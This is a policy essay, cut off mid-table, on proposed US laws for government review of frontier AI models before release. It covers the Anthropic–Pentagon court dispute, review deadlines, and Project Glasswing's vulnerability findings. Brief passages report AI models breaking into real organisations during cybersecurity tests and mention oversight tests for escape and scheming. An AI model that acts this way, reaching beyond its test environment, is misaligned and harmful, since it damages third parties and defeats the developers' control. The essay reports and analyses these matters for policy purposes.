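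Mark and Scher suggest that emergency legislation may also let the government restrict dangerous AI. This would help officials who had evidence of an imminent attack, but it would be a weak basis for reviewing every powerful model. GPT-5.6 did not obviously present an emergency.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when it received the June order. In late 2025 the Department of War had asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with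 it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that these measures were illegal. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalised the company without first giving it a fair process. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the government had backed away from its main security argument, which was based on the mistaken assumption that Anthropic could still access its models after installing them on national security systems. That left the claim that officials could not trust the company.

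The Associated Press expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In April, that court had declined to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain label while it considered the case (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

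Lin did not rule on the Fable 5 order, and the evidence that it was also a punishment is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that it proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. His denial is plausible, because the complaint came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and the government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. The government also lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, which would be unlikely if it mainly wanted to punish the company.

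Retaliation is therefore possible but unproven. Published criteria would make the suspicion easier to check, because outsiders could see whether officials had treated similar models alike. Without such criteria, even a well-founded order against a company that has criticised the government will look suspicious, and companies may avoid criticising the government to prevent trouble with their next release.

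Courts offer only partial protection against such abuse. Anthropic sued in March, and a California judge had blocked much of the government's ban by early April, but Lin did not reach her decision until late August. A court would have had to act unusually fast to rule on the Fable 5 order before Lutnick withdrew it. In a release case, the government would probably also have a better argument for skipping a hearing. Lin found no urgency in the Pentagon dispute, but officials could say that attackers might use a dangerous model at any moment.

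Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release. A few days before the June order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. But he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set the standards and the procedure.

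## The view that a law should fix the review

Since June, OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress from both parties have all proposed standing reviews of frontier models. Supporters want the law to specify in advance which models need a review, who carries it out, how long it takes and what happens at the end. They disagree most about whether the review should let the government stop a release or only examine the model.

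### The main proposals

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a review with fixed rules. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

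The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. In general, the developer could deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore combines a form of licensing with approval by default. Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing itself because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

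A framework from June, apparently OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, would give the reviewer less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an expert mark-up of the framework, explains that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. The mark-up warns that the less capacity CAISI had, the less the requirement would constrain developers. Even with plenty of staff, CAISI could only report what it found, and a developer could still release a model that had done badly.

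Anthropic's position has changed several times. In his June essay, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block releases and compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that, under a legislative framework Anthropic published with the essay, qualified third parties would test models for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. A government agency could then block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

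The draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress set a much higher bar for halting a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarises the details, which Politico reported in October. The government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model met these conditions. Only that department could then request a halt, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., would rule on the request. The court is probably the district court, although Truthout also calls it an appellate court.

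Anthropic defended the October draft by saying that it represented the June framework. But a risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might pose an unacceptable risk long before anyone tried to use it that way, and under the draft, officials might have had to wait for evidence of an attempt.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei returned to the broader test. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that nonetheless summarises the plan in detail, lists five principles:

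- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test the model, and the government could block it for unacceptable risk through a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier company would have to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, who would work much as bank supervisors do.
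- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- A qualified agency, for which Amodei suggests CAISI, would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes the essay and confirms that the blocking power would cover both training and deployment.

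Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they proposed shared standards based on the principles that society should limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, and that a developer should pass each new capability threshold only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. Altman added on X that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Published accounts of the essay mention no agency, deadline or power to block, so the plan is much looser than Amodei's.

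OpenAI made the unusual suggestion that perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, was the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If the text has N tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives each actual token a probability p, then perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p). A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

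A regulator could measure perplexity early, before the developer turns the model into a finished product. But the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Perplexity also does not measure hacking skill directly, and tools or later training can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI seems to recognise part of this problem, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

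The table compares the plans. A dash marks a point on which the published accounts give no rule.

| | American AI Security Act | OpenAI's June blueprint | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November essay | Altman and Brockman's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First release or substantial modification | Release | Evidence of danger, before or after release | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Reaching a capability threshold |
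| Reviewer | NSA | CAISI | Evaluators under the Commerce Department, then a federal court | Government agency or licensed testers | – |
| Deadline | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, length – | – | – | – |
| Default | Release if the government is late | Release if CAISI is late | Model stays available unless the court acts | – | – |
| Ground for refusal | NSA recommendations not carried out | None | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unacceptable risk, or inadequate safeguards for the model's capability | Inadequate safeguards for the threshold |
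| Appeal | – | Nothing to appeal | A court makes the decision | Defined administrative process, details – | – |
| Publication | – | – | June framework requires safety plans, system cards and six-monthly risk reports | Serious incidents, but not necessarily sensitive material | OpenAI would publish its own perplexity figures |

### When the review starts and who settles a dispute

KTVU lists several organisations besides Hugging Face that models broke into during cybersecurity tests. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and Meta blamed a configuration mistake for a break-in by its Muse model. Anthropic found three cases of its own after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Reviews that start before training or internal use, as Amodei proposes, would at least give someone outside the company a chance to check the test environment. They would also involve the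 government in many more decisions, including some about models that never reach the public.

The Fable 5 dispute is a useful test of plans for stopping a model. Officials learned of the workaround two days after the model went on sale. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, concentrates on reviews before deployment, so it might not have given them any new way to respond. Anthropic's October draft would have covered a model already on the market, but the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the workaround threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would probably have been hard if, as Anthropic claimed, much weaker models could find the same flaws.

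Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its sponsors are Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such orders. The bill would give officials a clearer power than export law did in June. But without a published standard and a quick appeal, it could write the case-by-case system into law.

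Appeals matter because a developer and a reviewer can disagree in good faith about a model. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could prevent a model from being cleared by default by issuing its recommendations on the last permitted day. A developer that thought them mistaken could probably sue, since federal law generally lets companies challenge final agency decisions, but the government might rely on classified evidence. An ordinary lawsuit also takes months and has no fixed deadline, so a deadline for the review alone does little for the developer.

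### Thirty days, sixty days and a seven-week lead

Speed matters commercially because leading models do not lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, models stayed at the top of that index for a median of 49 days.

The bill's extended 60-day review is 11 days longer than that. If one developer had to hold back a finished model for 60 days while its rivals released theirs freely, a better model would usually have appeared before launch. With the ordinary 30-day review, the developer would typically still have had about 19 days in the lead.

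If every leading developer faces the same review, users get each model later, but the companies keep roughly the same order and each lead lasts about as long as before. Developers the law doesn't cover gain ground. A company could still lose its place if the NSA extended that company's review and finished a rival's in 30 days, so the law would need to specify what justifies an extension. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not describe such a test.

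The review may also delay a release by less than its full length. A developer could submit a model while its own staff were still testing the safeguards, as OpenAI did when it briefed officials on GPT-5.6 for about a month before the preview. But if the model changed a lot in that time, the NSA would have reviewed a different model from the one users received. The bill's rule on substantial modifications is meant to prevent this, but it would need an exception for repairs the NSA had recommended. Otherwise, a developer that fixed one problem could have to start the review again.

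A fixed review period becomes a greater burden as development speeds up. According to KTVU, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. If releases become more frequent as well, a 30-day review will take up a larger share of the time between them.

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would stop a company from using a new model to improve later ones, but it would not by itself stop customers from using the model. The waiting period could run at the same time as the government's review, in which case it would add little delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. The proposed law would make that wait at least four times as long.

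### What merger review suggests about default clearance

US merger law has used deadlines of this kind since 1976. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can complete the deal. Either agency can issue a "second request" for more information, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. To stop the merger, the agency generally has to ask a federal court for an order.

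Default clearance works reasonably well for mergers because most are harmless and only a small share receive a second request. Frontier models are different because there are few of them and a reviewer would have reason to look closely at nearly every one. The second request is also open-ended, unlike the American AI Security Act. Large investigations often take many months, so merger law's 30 days are a quick screening period for the easy cases.

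Reviewers can also fall behind, as happened in the merger system. When filings surged in 2021, the FTC began sending companies letters warning that its investigation remained open and that they would complete their deals at their own risk. It could do this because the end of the waiting period does not make a merger lawful, and the government can still sue to undo it. An AI law could likewise let the government act against a hosted model after the review period ends, but default clearance would be riskier for open weights.

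### What drug review suggests about deadlines

American drug law once had default clearance too. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew its application in 1962. Congress abolished automatic clearance the same year and required new drugs to have FDA approval before sale.

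A reviewer can stretch a short deadline by asking for more information, as Kelsey did, so a 30-day limit on AI reviews means little unless the law defines a complete submission. The extra time prevented a disaster in the thalidomide case, but an official could use the same power to hold up a company for worse reasons.

The FDA now has target dates for its drug reviews. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications on time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the usual target is ten months after a 60-day filing period, or six months if the drug receives priority. If the FDA misses the date, the company has to keep waiting, which protects the public better than default clearance but gives an understaffed reviewer less reason to hurry.

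Even target dates may affect the quality of decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before it had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving one of the FDA's most serious warnings, compared with drugs approved at other times. The estimates were very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

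FDA staff argued in the same journal that the researchers had made mistakes about some drugs and that the agency's records did not support the finding. The researchers corrected their dataset but stood by their conclusion. The bunching of approvals is easier to establish than harm from rushed reviews, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more problems.

If rushing explains part of the pattern, an AI reviewer with 30 days and default clearance would face more pressure than the FDA did. An FDA official who needs another month can miss the target and keep the drug off the market, but an NSA official in that position after the extension would have to make up a recommendation, find the submission incomplete or allow the release.

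In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that drug approval is a good model for AI if legislators copy it too simply. The FDA reviews a product with a fixed composition for stated medical uses, whereas a frontier model has no short list of uses and can change after release when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. This makes it hard to define what the regulator has approved. Reviewers also may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are. An AI failure can also spread well beyond the user, and responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, the company that built a product with it and the user.

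Drug approval also depends on experiments that regulators understand. A clinical trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not, and the FDA has decades of experience judging the results. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much newer. Carpenter and Ezell think better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems, so they mainly object to adopting a full licensing system before anyone knows what evidence a developer should provide.

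### Checking the company instead of each model

Most existing AI laws avoid the need for a review deadline by checking how a company manages risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they deploy them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and an Illinois measure, SB 315, relies on audits. Under these laws, a company does not have to wait for a government body to finish testing each model.

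Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to apply much of this nationally. They published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules for frontier models largely mirror the state laws. Large developers would publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their plans for protecting model weights and their procedures for deciding on internal use and deployment. They would review these documents at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days. They could publish a transparency report on a new model on the day they release it.

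Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines an assessment as a review by a licensed outside body of a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which describes the disasters a company should plan for, includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic's October draft uses almost the same number, but as part of what the government must prove before it can stop a model.

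This approach suits companies that release models often, because an auditor can examine their procedures without delaying each launch. It can also cover models that a company uses internally. But a company may follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model, or write procedures that look better than what it actually does. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he expects companies to prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to.

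The European Union combines duties of this kind with a power to intervene. Besides requiring incident reports, its AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Providers do not need permission before each release, so the Act puts less pressure on a reviewer before launch than the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would. After a release, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

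An earlier American bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have gone further before release by having the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have to start standardised evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days of enactment. The tests would cover loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", among other dangers. The department has long experience of classified technical work, but 90 days would be very little time to create reliable tests for all these dangers.

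### Would a review protect the largest companies?

Sacks, whose objections to licensing helped shape the June order, also opposes a statutory review. In August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and that China would win as a result, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He pointed out that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration can take years to approve new products.

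A hard deadline is a good answer to the fear of an endless queue, and default clearance is an even better one. They also make Sacks' comparison with the FDA less apt, because the American AI Security Act would clear a model after at most 60 days even if the government hadn't finished its review. But the reviewer would need enough staff. Otherwise it would often miss the deadline, and few models would be fully reviewed even though review was mandatory. Fees like those that drug companies pay could help fund the staff, though they would make the reviewer partly dependent on the companies it reviews.

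Critics also dispute the threshold Anthropic would use to separate frontier developers from smaller ones. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that the company's sample legislation sets it at 10^25 operations, although current frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If the complaint is right, a law supposedly aimed at the leading companies could also cover developers well behind them.

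Anthropic's definition combines compute with financial conditions, however. The Decoder reports that the June framework would cover a developer above 10^25 operations only if it also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt. Anthropic also wants the government to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. The complaint quoted by Hot Air does not mention the financial conditions, though critics would have a stronger case if the sample legislation had dropped them.

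The doubts about the evaluators' independence matter more if the law makes their tests compulsory. Hot Air goes much too far in claiming that Anthropic controls the evaluators because they belong to the same AI safety movement. But if private bodies test Anthropic's rivals, the law should at least prevent them from depending on Anthropic for money. The October draft might have allowed companies to pay the evaluators' salaries, which Truthout calls a conflict of interest. NSA reviewers would avoid that problem but could still face political pressure.

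Critics also say that a US law would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. Hot Air cites a benchmark index on which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. If the gap is that small, even a 30-day delay would hurt an American company, but this is only one index and others may show a larger gap. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, according to thezvi. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

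In his November essay, Amodei answered Sacks' worry about product liability. He wrote that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that regulation should add to existing liability without replacing it. If Congress followed that advice, a company could still be sued after a clean NSA review.

Some people think these plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts doubt Amodei's proposal would stop the most dangerous advances. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers a ban or a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The blocking power he proposes could act much like a ban on a model that its developer cannot make safe, but the developer could try again after improving its safeguards.

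### Public opinion and the prospects in Congress

*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025) found that 80% of U.S. adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 58% of U.S. adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

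Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither included a choice between a 30-day review, an audit and a court order. They are stronger evidence that voters would accept a law than that voters want a particular one. People may also become less patient when a rule delays a product they use.

Congress may find it harder to agree on what happens to state laws than on how long a review should last. The Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but concludes that this provision would make it do more harm than good as written. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that dislike following several sets of rules have less reason to support a federal law that leaves state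 rules in place.

Unsettled definitions could delay reviews even after a law passes. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. The American AI Security Act would leave important details to Commerce Department rules, so the first 30-day review might begin long after the president signed the bill.

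Any bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then take control of Congress, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That may help a mandatory review, although the main proposals already have sponsors from both parties. Gottheimer says he will judge the next Congress by whether the House can pass a good bill and get it through the Senate.

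Trump could veto any review law that Congress passes. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and has written that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a Democratic majority would also need many Republican votes. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill. Sponsors might try to attach a model review to a later defence bill, since members are reluctant to let it fail.

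A veto is likely but not certain. The accord that Trump signed in September said it might make sense to turn its controls into law, and his officials stopped two models in June without a statute written for the purpose. A bill that gave the NSA a defined role, limited each review to 30 days and guaranteed release if the government was late would leave the White House with less discretion than it used in June. But it would give officials a legal right, which they lack under the June order, to see a model that its developer would prefer not to show them.

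## How much safety a delay buys

A 30-day hold improves safety only if someone uses the time to prepare. For hacking risks, the plan is for trusted partners to use the new model to find flaws in their software, fix them and get the fixes to users before attackers have an equally capable model. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can do this and how soon attackers catch up.

A delay also gives the developer time to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, said the company was withholding models like Claude Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said the company had still not developed them, yet it launched Fable 5 a week later. One likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards,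 since Fable 5's classifiers also refuse many harmless requests.

### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also admitted other organisations, bringing the first group to about 50 members. On 2 June it announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations.

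Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June, so the first group had a head start of nine weeks. The second group had a week at most, and each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

According to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Outside defenders could use it for only about half of that time, although Anthropic was also scanning open-source software for flaws.

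The head start was valuable because Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test based on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. The test was easier than a real attack because each attempt began with a crash someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed several of Firefox's defences. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the test.

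By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total, based on a survey of some of the partners, of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check either claim, and part of the survey period falls after Fable 5's launch.

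### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

There is no comparable total for how many of those flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone, and that those repairs do not appear in Anthropic's public records.

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's own scan of open-source software more closely. By 22 May the scan had found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software and knew of 97 patches, about 6% of the reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly seven in eight reported flaws apparently still had no patch seven months after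 the launch, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Some critics think these results are poor. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches, objected that Anthropic would not release details, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger.

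That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers could hardly fix tens of thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to them. The ledger's 217 fixes are also hard to reconcile with the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard for the same date.

VulnCheck points out that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their software. Mythos also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Help Net Security reports figures on 27 flaws with official identifiers, compiled by Echo, a software supply chain company. Mythos had rated eight of the flaws critical, but only one of those ratings stood after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. In one case, Mythos had not taken into account that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

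There are not enough people to catch these mistakes. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. A 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's would end before the average patch was ready, even if a partner found the flaw on the first day.

Organisations that own the code can move much faster. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, in the three weeks after its launch. The tool ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April with help from Mythos, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A short preview is therefore most useful to a company with its own code and engineers who can drop other work,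 and much less useful to a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings.

It is difficult to tell how many attacks any of this prevented. VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have been interested in them.

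### A patch can also help attackers

A patch protects people only after they install it. Until then, it can put them at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

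Attackers no longer need Mythos to turn software fixes into exploits. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before Mozilla sends users the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

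The software industry has long allowed for slow updates. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Even the nine-week Mythos head start was shorter than the standard 90 days.

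A limited preview can leave some people worse off. If partners publish hundreds of patches in a few weeks and a hospital takes three months to install them, attackers have three months to study the patches. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn regards deploying patches as the remaining hard part now that models can find and fix flaws quickly.

### How soon attackers catch up

The head start can last even after a rival releases a closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview, but attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The danger grows with the number of such models, because attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate protection.

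An open-weight equivalent would be a clearer end point, since anyone could remove its safeguards. There are several estimates of how far open models are behind:

- In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January.
- In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag on hacking at four to seven months. It had been six to ten months for most of 2025.
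- In November, Amodei wrote that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

These figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch's four months is for general capability, averaged over many benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in the simulation.

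Amodei's 12 months is close to a maximum, as the Associated Press reports it, whereas the other two figures describe typical or measured gaps. He may also have been including unreleased models. Epoch counts from public release dates, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead by perhaps two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

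All of these comparisons measure past gaps. An open model matching a closed one from four months ago does not mean that open models will match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 was already at 60. AISI likewise warns that its estimate cannot predict when open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

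That jump seems to have taken longer to copy. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicted that China would still need some months to match Mythos, which partners had been using since April. Z.ai's own results were more favorable to GLM-5.3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Still, an open model can do damage before it matches Mythos, as the Firefox experiment showed.

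### A worked example

Suppose an open-weight equivalent of a new model arrives 120 days after trusted partners get access. That lag is the longest head start defenders could have. A 13-day preview gives the partners exclusive use for about a ninth of that time, and a 30-day hold for a quarter. The table adds the 63 days of Mythos Preview and two longer lags.

| Days until an open equivalent | 13-day preview | 30-day hold | 63 days, as with Mythos Preview |
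|---|---|---|---|
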